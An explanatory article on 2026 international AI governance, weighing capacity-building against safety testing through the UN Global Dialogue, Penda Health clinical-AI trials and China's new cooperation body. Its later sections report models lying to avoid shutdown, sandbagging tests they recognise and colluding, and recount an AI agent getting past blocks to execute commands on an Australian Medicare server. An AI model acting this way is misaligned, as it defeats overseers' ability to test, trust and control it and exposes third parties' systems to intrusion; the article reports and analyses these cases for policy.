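# Capacity-building and safety testing as priorities in international AI governance

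## What capacity-building and safety testing mean, and how they came to be ranked against each other

Capacity-building and safety testing are two of the main aims of international cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI). Capacity-building means helping a country gain the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use, adapt and govern AI. Safety testing means checking whether an AI system can cause harm, and how often it does, before or after its release. Governments and organisations disagree about which should come first, though few oppose either aim. A United Nations consultation in 2026 made this disagreement public.

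The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals in the consultation to prepare the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, helps run its secretariat. On the opening day, the ITU announced in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high. Later that month, in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) asked a closed forum on AI cooperation how, given this split, global AI governance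 bodies should prioritise the two.

### What the ranking measured

The UN let respondents select up to four of seven themes as "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity", without asking them to put the themes in order. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that works on economic policy, reproduced the question in its submission. Respondents could select both "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and "AI capacity-building", which were separate themes. The announced ranking is therefore most likely a tally of how many respondents in each group selected each theme.

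A tally of that sort can rank one theme first even when nearly everybody chose both. In a hypothetical survey of 60 governments, if 55 ticked capacity-building and 52 ticked safety, capacity-building would come first even though at least 47 governments ticked both (55 + 52 − 60 = 47). The ITU's announcement gives no figures by group, so it doesn't show how wide the real gap was or how many governments answered. Any firmer reading of the split would have to start with the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website, which has a page of insights from the submissions and another that collects the submissions themselves.

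The wording also pointed respondents towards their own work. The OECD explained its selection by what it could contribute to the Dialogue. A ministry that trains civil servants and buys computers might likewise tick capacity-building because that is what it can contribute, even if its minister worried more about unsafe models. A university laboratory that tests models might tick safety for the same reason. Some of the split may come from this division of labour, but the totals alone don't show how much.

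Respondents also meant different things by safety. The Global South Alliance, in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), chose safety and left capacity-building off its list of four. (UN documents use "Global South" for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.) The Alliance said trustworthiness has to include democratic oversight and public accountability as well as technical robustness, and it asked the Dialogue to move beyond past summits' narrow focus on "AI safety". In answer to another question it called for financing and capacity-building, and suggested building on the proposed Global Fund on AI, so its choice of safety does not seem to be a vote against the governments' ranking. CFG, a think tank, also chose safety and not capacity-building. The tally counts its answer the same way as the Alliance's, but CFG's proposals include an expert group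 on common methods for auditing AI, which is much closer to testing.

The respondents chose to answer an open call, so they were not a representative sample. The UN (2026) counted governments, civil society, companies and individuals from all its regional groups among them, but only those with the staff and interest to reply did so. A count of governments gives each state the same weight, whatever the size of its AI industry. Most of the UN's 193 members are developing countries, so such a count would lean towards their concerns if developing and developed countries replied at the same rate.

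Governments' statements in Geneva fit the result fairly well. *Dialogue as Governance* (Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, *EJIL: Talk!*, 2026) compares the official statements and finds governments divided over human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to them explicitly, while the Group of 77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries), Türkiye and Japan did not mention them. The three lawyers thought governments could deliver commitments on only one recurring theme, universal access to AI technology together with the ability to set conditions on that access. This is evidence that governments agree most easily on capacity-building. It is weaker evidence that they would give up safety testing to get it, since nobody asked them to choose.

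### The terms, and four kinds of spending

Both aims are broad. The General Assembly's wording on capacity-building, which the UN reprints in its outline of the Dialogue's themes, concerns access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries. Civil-society groups went further in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, asking states to commit to technical, institutional and human-rights capacities. The Assembly's wording on safety is shorter and refers only to the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems. Neither Assembly passage mentions testing, so a respondent who cared most about a country's ability to test AI for itself had no obvious option to choose.

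Testers look for harms from two sources. Model risk comes from what a model can do, wherever people use it. A model that can find and exploit flaws in banking software poses that risk in both Nairobi and Oslo. Deployment risk comes from how a system works with particular users, languages and institutions. A medical chatbot that gives sound advice in English may misread a description of symptoms in Hausa, or send a patient to a clinic that does not exist. Deployment risk is greatest for low-resource languages, which have little machine-readable text or speech for training or testing AI, and for low-resource communities, whose language, income or public services leave them with little data, money or expertise for AI.

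With that distinction in hand, one can divide the money that might go to either priority into four kinds of spending.

| Kind of spending | What the money buys | Priority it serves |
|---|---|---|
| General capacity | Training, computing power, connectivity | Capacity-building |
| Local adaptation | Changes to a system, or to the service around it, so that it works for a particular language, institution or group of users | Capacity-building |
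| Evaluation capacity | A country's ability to test AI systems itself, in its own languages and conditions | Both |
| Frontier testing | Tests of the most capable models for dangers such as cyberattack, biological misuse and loss of human control | Safety |

Suppose a health ministry wants a chatbot to answer pregnant women's questions in a language with little written text. Funding for general capacity would pay for the network connection and for staff to run the service. Funding for local adaptation would pay for recordings of the language, for retraining the model on them, and perhaps for a nurse who takes over when the chatbot is unsure. Funding for evaluation capacity would pay for midwives and linguists to write several hundred realistic questions, put them to the system and count the dangerous answers, and for an office with the authority to delay the launch if there are too many.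 Funding for frontier testing would pay for specialists to test whether the underlying model could help somebody make a pathogen. That result matters to every user of the model, including the ministry, which is unlikely to have the specialists.

The midwives' test is safety testing because it measures how often a system does harm. It is also capacity-building, because the people, the questions and the office remain in the country and can be used to test the next system. A government that ticked only "capacity-building" and a laboratory that ticked only "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" could both have had this work in mind.

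Speakers at the Dialogue discussed evaluation as a matter of both capacity and safety. In the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*, the session on safe AI, the co-chair from Costa Rica began with unequal capacity. She said that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Countries and companies with the most computing power also have more say over which risks testers measure, which languages they cover and whose certificates are accepted. She called this a "concentration of evidence", and proposed that before the 2027 Dialogue countries should work on multilingual methods of evaluation and on ways to recognise one another's tests. (Regulators call it reliance when one of them uses another's test results instead of repeating the tests.) Her fellow co-chair, Rebecca Finlay of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, began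 with the evidence on safety. She wanted to deepen the science of evaluation around the world and to link the UN's scientific work with that of the AI safety institutes. These are public bodies that test advanced AI models and develop methods for doing so, though their official names vary; the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Official accounts of capacity-building seldom separate out the capacity to evaluate AI. At a later UN session, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a UNESCO official presented a survey of the UN's own work. It counted 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN entities, only 87 of which involved more than one entity. AI tools (508) and research products (498) dominated the portfolio, while training and the reporting of outcomes together came to 152. She gave no figure for initiatives that help a country test AI,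 so an outsider cannot tell from these numbers how much of the UN's capacity-building already serves safety.

### How the two agendas grew

The two priorities developed largely in separate forums. In November 2023 the British government invited a limited group of countries and companies to Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre summit engagement* gives the summit's purpose as agreeing on international action that "promotes safety at the frontier of AI". Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the same time, and in April 2024 the two institutes signed what the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* describes as the first formal partnership of its kind. Frontier testing thus began among a few governments with access to the leading companies, or at least to the specialists.

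The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, took up AI a few months after Bletchley. In March 2024 it adopted resolution 78/265, drafted by the United States, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. In July it adopted resolution 78/311, drafted by China, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. Both were adopted without a vote. The American text also urged help for developing countries, and many states sponsored both resolutions, so the two texts do not show a clean split between an American priority on safety and a Chinese priority on capacity-building.

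Some observers thought the UN should leave frontier safety largely to others. *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (Kerry, 2024) responded to a leaked draft from the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts the Secretary-General had appointed the year before. Kerry wrote that fast-growing networks on AI policy and safety had already produced unprecedented international cooperation. He argued that the UN should promote access and capacity-building and draw on those networks instead of building a structure above them. If many governments see the UN's role this way, their answers to a UN questionnaire would favour capacity-building even where they rate safety just as highly at home.

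The Advisory Body had proposed both a scientific panel and a global dialogue, according to IISD's *UN calls for inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. World leaders took up both proposals in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly set up the two bodies by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. Paragraph 4 of the resolution lists seven themes for the Dialogue, with safe, secure and trustworthy AI as item (a) and capacity gaps as item (b). The UN then turned the seven themes into a questionnaire that let respondents choose at most four, so safety and capacity-building, which had separate histories, became options on the same list.

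The summits after Bletchley meanwhile moved gradually towards the UN's wider range of subjects, as their names reflect. The AI Action Summit in Paris (February 2025) and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (February 2026) followed the 2024 summit in Seoul. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, supported the New Delhi declaration, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The declaration describes secure and trustworthy AI as the foundation for economic and social benefits, and contains only voluntary initiatives, including one to pool research capabilities across countries.

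### The Scientific Panel, the Dialogue and its first results

Resolution 79/325 created separate bodies for assessing evidence and for debate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, who serve in a personal capacity. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Each year the Panel assesses the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, but it makes no policy recommendations. Its chairs argued that recommendations would politicise the work. The General Assembly excluded military AI from the remit of the new bodies. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes this gap as awkward because the technology has both civilian and military uses.

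The Panel published its preliminary report a week before the Geneva meeting, and the report offered support for both sides of the split. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, and the divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence AI's development as well as from unequal access. The Panel also found that the capacity of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to do software work doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Some participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues convened credited the report with extending the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security.

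The Dialogue is the political half. Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, by the UN's count, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Participants exchange experience and look for common approaches, but they cannot make binding decisions. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, whereas the Panel has a three-year term. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea will chair that session. They will have to go further than their predecessors, because the task is now to work towards common understandings on priority areas, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

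They inherit an 18-page summary that the first Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, released on 8 September 2026. López and Tammsaar observed four areas of emerging convergence, whose text appears in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build "capacity, not access alone".
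- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children from AI-related harms in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to seek inclusive and interoperable approaches.

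Capacity appears in the first area and is the whole subject of the second. None of the four mentions safety testing, although risk, harm to children and interoperability are all related to it. Judging by these paragraphs, the Dialogue ended closer to the governments' ranking than to everyone else's, which is unsurprising for a process that member states lead. But a list of convergences shows what participants could agree on, which can differ from what they thought urgent. On the opening day, Secretary-General António Guterres had named safety as his top priority, and speakers at the session on safe AI made detailed requests for comparable tests. Participants may widely support testing in general but still lack agreement on whose tests count and in which languages.

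## The case for putting capacity first

People who want capacity-building to come first argue that a country without skills, computing power and working institutions gains little from AI and can make little use of other people's safety tests. At the UN, developing-country governments make this case largely through the Group of 77. Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, reports that Uruguay, speaking for the group, said success depended on international cooperation, equitable access, shared prosperity and narrower digital divides. Danish is a programme officer at the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, and writes in a personal capacity. China's government also makes the case and has founded an international organisation to act on it. Several of the Global South Alliance's complaints about the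 AI market support the same conclusion, although the alliance left capacity-building off its own list.

These texts make four arguments for putting capacity first. The first is that people lose benefits while their countries wait. The second is that foreign suppliers can withdraw the systems a country relies on. The third is that the few who can test AI write the rules for everyone else. The fourth is that a government without trained staff cannot act on a safety warning. Each argument calls for a somewhat different kind of capacity, so evidence for one does not support the others.

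### Benefits lost while countries wait

Danish argues that developing countries need large investments in skills, infrastructure and practical applications before they can use AI to raise productivity, and that they risk falling further behind in the meantime. These countries already contribute data, users and labour to the AI economy but receive little of its value. Claims about whole economies are hard to check, so the best evidence on lost benefits comes from individual services.

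Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who sees patients on her own, told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart defect she would have missed "on any other day". She credited AI Consult, a tool that double-checks her work, with catching it, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One case proves little, but researchers have twice studied the tool at Penda Health, the network of clinics that uses it.

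*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks clinicians' notes as they work. When a clinician fills in part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on, the software sends the notes and a summary of the relevant clinical guidelines to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, or red for a warning of possible danger that the clinician must read before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision.

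From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 Nairobi clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors of every kind, though for diagnosis and treatment the difference was small at first:

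| Kind of error | Reduction in the first month (initial training only) | Reduction in the next seven weeks (active coaching) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (could be chance) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (could be chance) | 13% |

In the later period, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Over Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 22,000 fewer diagnostic errors and 29,000 fewer treatment errors. The same figures imply that the raters found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits conducted without the tool, and a treatment error in more than half.

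The study has serious limits. OpenAI paid for it, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly more often than chance would predict on whether it contained an error. They also judged written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better note-taking. About 60% of patients gave no answer to a follow-up call. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

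A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes with the tool. The tool appeared to save 15 cents a patient on antibiotics, more than the four cents a patient spent on using the model, but that comparison leaves out any other costs of the tool.

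The tool improved what clinicians did, but nobody has yet shown that it made patients healthier. The trial was too small to show whether it did, or to rule out rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Penda is a private urban network with regular audits, so the benefit might be larger in clinics that make more mistakes, or smaller in clinics that cannot support the software.

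One objection is that access to a tool brings no benefit by itself. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) makes the same point by comparing AI to electricity, which reached factories decades before productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. Penda's first month fits this account. Clinicians had the tool and some training, yet treatment errors barely fell until managers began coaching them and showing them how they compared with colleagues. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, since Penda's engineers also fixed slow responses during that month.

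Advocates of capacity can accept the objection, because they ask for skills and institutions along with access. The objection is a reason for donors to pay for trainers as well as subscriptions. But it also means that the benefits will take longer to arrive and cost more than four cents a patient. Penda had kept electronic records since 2017. It had also raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, using simple non-AI decision trees and other quality work. A public clinic that still keeps paper records might gain more from improvements like these than from AI Consult.

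The Penda studies are weaker support for putting capacity *ahead* of testing, because testing on Penda's scale need not make patients wait. Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases while clinicians were already using an early version of the tool, found no harmful advice, and then built the next version.

### Dependence on systems that others can withdraw

A country that does adopt AI will usually depend on a few foreign suppliers. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%, according to the United Nations Panel. Private firms produced 91% of that year's notable models. At some steps in the supply chain, one company has 80% or more of the world market: ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes those chips, and Nvidia designs chips for AI. The cluster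 figures leave out clusters that their owners keep secret, but these are unlikely to account for such a wide gap.

Suppliers, or the governments that regulate them, can cut off a customer at any of these steps. The Panel writes of the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support", which wider access to computing would reduce. Even partners of the United States now worry about being cut off. Pax Silica is a US-led group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Tanner and colleagues report that many of the signatories were seeking reassurance about access to American models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Governments outside the group have at least as much reason for concern. In Geneva, Guterres asked for "locked-in" access for developing countries, which would amount to a promise from the suppliers.

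Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give firmer protection because the producer cannot revoke them and sensitive data can stay in the country. The Panel also warns that the producer cannot see or stop misuse, and that users can remove the safeguards by training the model further. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many countries as facing a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. Both options still depend on a supplier of chips.

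Almost no country can be fully independent, because some 190 countries share 10% of the computing power. Pooling resources is more realistic. Chatham House points to Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners, and to an African initiative that develops models in African languages and prices its services in local currencies.

The ability to change supplier is a cheaper kind of protection. Penda built AI Consult as a set of instructions to a general-purpose model, so its engineers can substitute a different model. If OpenAI withdrew its service, the clinics could switch, provided somebody checked whether the new model's alerts were as good. The Global South Alliance warns of vendor lock-in, in which a lack of common standards ties poorer countries to one company's products. A small country worried about withdrawal may therefore be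 better off hiring engineers and testers who make switching possible before buying a data centre.

### Rules written by the few who can test

According to a UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) count cited by the Panel, 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

The count of 118 predates the Geneva Dialogue, which drew delegations from 163 countries. If all of those were UN members, at least 88 of the 118 must have attended, since the UN has only 75 other members. But a two-day meeting gives a delegation little influence over technical rules. Danish complains that governments discuss AI in many forums with overlapping agendas and sometimes contradictory approaches, which has pushed developing countries' priorities aside. A ministry with two or three specialists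 cannot follow all of these forums.

Testers shape rules because a regulator who wants to limit a danger has to measure it, and will often use a measure that already exists. The "concentration of evidence" that the Costa Rican co-chair described in Geneva can therefore carry over into the rules. According to the United Nations Panel, the companies being evaluated now design most of the safety evaluation methods. The Panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa, which might use mobile-money platforms and local languages. A fraud test built around English emails from banks could miss it, and a government without its own testers would struggle to show that the test was inadequate.

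The Global South Alliance also alleges "ethics dumping", by which it means the use of experimental AI in countries that have no rules for it. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, China's president, Xi (2026), called for help with capacity-building in the Global South to prevent a "new historical injustice". He also opposed placing one country's security above that of others, which can be read as a criticism of American export controls.

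This argument supports a narrower kind of spending than its proponents usually request. To have a say in how others test AI, a government needs evaluation capacity and officials who can present its results to the experts who draft standards. Faster connections and general AI courses would not give it that influence. The Panel similarly warns that countries without infrastructure or testing capacity of their own may lose the chance to influence emerging global standards.

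### Warnings that nobody can act on

Suppose an AI safety institute in a rich country finds that a widely used model sometimes recommends dangerous doses of a common drug, and publishes the result. A health ministry elsewhere can protect patients only if someone there reads the warning and knows which clinics use the model, and someone can change the software or order the clinics to stop using it. The Panel finds that the capacity to act on existing evidence of risk is very uneven, and that most countries depend on systems they cannot inspect, audit or fully adapt. Most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff. The Global South Alliance describes structural constraints on both writing and enforcing AI rules.

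Direct evidence about ministries is scarce, but the Penda clinics offer a small-scale parallel. AI Consult warns clinicians there with red alerts. It also generated alerts for clinicians without the tool but hid them, which let Korom and colleagues compare the two groups. At first the warnings changed little, and 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. After the software fixes and the coaching, the share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

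In the later trial, where clinicians had no extra incentives to use the tool, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 cases. These alerts concerned patient care, not faults in an AI system, and clinicians with a queue of patients work under different pressures than regulators do. Still, many of the warnings had little effect even though they were mostly sound, took almost no effort to send and appeared on the screen at the right moment, advantages that a technical report from a foreign institute lacks.

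The staff who would act on a warning are largely the same people who would run a local test. They know which systems are in use, have access to the records and have some authority over the service. But they need warnings to act on, and most warnings about dangers that come from the model itself will have to come from testers abroad.

### China's offer

Of the governments that make this case, China's has the largest offer to go with it. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years. He also promised centres for AI applications with six groups of states, among them the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and the use of MAZU, a weather-warning system that relies on AI, for 30 countries. If roughly 130 developing countries shared the training places equally,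 each would get seven or eight a year. (How this compares with the sums other donors have pledged is a matter for the later section on money.)

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and global governance and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It is outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the signing. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance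 body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also names Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cameroon.

Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Tanzania and Iran, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to a Foreign Ministry briefing reported in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026). The ministry's spokesman said China would now work to get the organisation running, with a focus on capacity-building in the Global South.

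Critics think China's generosity is motivated by diplomacy and exports. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says China is using the organisation to compete with the United States over AI governance and to move the Global South onto Chinese technology. Speakers at the forum convened by Tanner and colleagues described the organisation as more an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said that few African countries had joined, although ten of the 29 signatories are African. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said China was "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through capacity-building and portraying itself as the voice of countries left behind.

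The usual reply is that a self-interested offer can still be useful. Schaefer herself finds this one more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to start technology bodies, because many developing countries cannot afford the best American models and distrust institutions they did not help build. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, thinks the promise of protection from exclusion will appeal to leaders of any country without a leading AI laboratory, which is most countries. China's motive also matters less when the recipient can keep what it receives. The forum's speakers thought China had so far done more to build capacity through open-weight models than through diplomatic commitments, and a government that has downloaded such a model can keep it even if relations with China worsen. That government has no assurance of getting the next model, however, and Schaefer notes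 speculation that rising costs and risks will push Chinese companies to stop releasing their models openly.

By the same standard, if China goes on running MAZU, training places are worth more to a recipient than the system is, because trained people can work with anyone's technology. Xi did not say whether the courses will teach people to test AI, including Chinese systems. But he called for AI to remain under human control and for measures against losing that control, so China's version of the argument includes safety. At the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva that same month, a Chinese research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating models. A partner country could reasonably ask for some of the 5,000 places to go to evaluators.

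Recipients have some bargaining power because more than one government wants to partner with them. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at its June summit in Washington. Three weeks later, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister was in Shanghai to sign China's agreement.

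## The case for putting safety testing first

People who want safety testing to come first argue that testing a widely used model can protect its users everywhere, whereas a place on a training course helps one person in one country. They also argue that dangerous models are arriving too quickly to delay testing. Yoshua Bengio, the UN Panel's Canadian co-chair, warned in UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* that researchers have no way to rule out a catastrophe as AI grows more capable, whether people misuse it or it acts by itself.

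Bengio did not say in the interview that governments should pay for tests before they pay for training. He asked for more governments to understand how AI might develop. In the consultation, most groups other than governments ranked the broad theme of safety first. The case for giving testing that place has five premises:

1. The gravest harms from AI cross borders.
2. A few firms build the models that could cause them.
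3. Testing those models protects people in every country at once.
4. The models' capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure them.
5. Some of the harms could never be undone.

### How well the premises hold

Software flaws are the clearest example of a danger that crosses borders, because countries use the same software. The United Nations Panel reports that in spring 2026, new models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. A model also turned published flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into reliable ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine. Anyone with such a model could attack a hospital in almost any country. The evidence on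 biological weapons is weaker. The Panel says AI is lowering the expertise needed to make them, but lists the size of the risk among the questions science cannot yet answer.

Rein Tammsaar, the Dialogue's Estonian co-chair, told UN News that the concentration of leading developers in the United States and China "leaves other countries with a lot of questions". The concentration also makes testing easier, because testers can cover most of the danger by examining the products of a few developers. Open-weight models are harder to cover, because a user who retrains one has in effect made a new, untested model.

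Suppose testers find that a model used in 150 countries will write malicious code for anyone who describes the request as a school exercise. The developer corrects the model once, and people in all 150 countries are safer, including those whose governments paid nothing. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. It is worth paying for collectively, but each government is tempted to let others pay. A poor country that expects Britain or the United States to fund frontier testing can therefore value the tests highly and still spend its own money on training people. This shared benefit is a good reason for the world to fund testing, but a much weaker reason for every government to put it first. Correcting the model also does not remove deployment risks.

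Strong evidence shows that AI capabilities are growing quickly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best models' scores rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% in 2026, according to the United Nations Panel. On Humanity's Last Exam, which researchers designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. If the length of the software tasks that agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows three- to eightfold in a year. Testers who take a year to design and agree on a method will then apply it to agents far more capable than those they designed it for.

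The Panel's only comment on permanence is that mistakes with AI "are not always reversible". Nobody could recall an engineered virus, or an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But advocates of capacity-building fear permanent losses too. Tammsaar said developing countries worry that the divide could leave them so far behind that they never catch up, and if a patient dies because a clinic lacked a diagnostic tool, that loss is also permanent. Permanence is a reason to put testing first only if the disasters that tests might prevent are large enough, or likely enough, to outweigh these losses, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely those disasters are.

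### The evidence dilemma

Fast progress and permanent harm together create what the United Nations Panel calls an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers can act now on weak evidence or wait for better evidence that may arrive too late to prevent the harm. For example, a regulator deciding whether companies may let AI agents run a power grid could settle the question with several years of accident records, but collecting those records would require letting agents run the grid first.

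Testing offers a partial way out, because testers can produce some of the evidence in advance, in a setting where failure costs little. That works only if the tests are good. The Panel gives six reasons why they are falling behind:

- Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. Government experts mostly see the test data that companies choose to share.
- A model may have memorised the answers to a published test during training, so its score is a poor guide to how it will handle new questions. Testers increasingly keep their questions private for this reason.
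- Models now get almost full marks on many tests, which makes those tests useless for telling a very capable model from an even better one.
- Models sometimes deceive people. Researchers have observed them lying and cheating to avoid being shut down.
- Models may recognise that somebody is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness.
- Agents use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and methods for testing them are immature. Several agents working together can also fail or collude in ways that no test of a single agent would reveal.

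Evaluation awareness is especially troublesome in a model that can also deceive. If testers ask a model 100 questions about making a pathogen and it recognises the test, it could answer badly on purpose, either because somebody instructed it to or of its own accord. The testers would then record a dangerous model as harmless. Repeating the test would not help if the model recognised it every time. A high score would still be informative, since a model would have little reason to fake a dangerous skill, but a low score would be less reassuring than it looked.

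The Panel describes three responses. Testers can build realistic environments in which a model carries out a task instead of answering questions, though these cost more and few organisations have invested enough in them. If the developer gives them access, researchers can examine the model's internal activity, for instance by training a second program to predict from it whether the model's answers are honest. Governments and companies can also monitor models after release, and the European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Monitoring is valuable, but it raises the same dilemma because the evidence arrives after the harm.

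Advocates usually treat the lag as a reason to spend more on testing. A sceptic could reply that a misleading pass is worse than no test, because it leads a government to trust a model it should distrust. The Panel's six reasons support funding better methods over running today's tests more often.

### An intrusion in Australia

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government computer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it turned to a statistics portal run by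 Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

The agent got past repeated blocks, according to the AI Incident Database. Without an account or password, it made the server carry out instructions sent through the portal's public page. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

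Australian officials learned of the intrusion from OpenAI 83 days later. The company's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The agent was therefore probably being trained or tested at the time. OpenAI waited 29 days, then at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the intrusion nine days after the email arrived.

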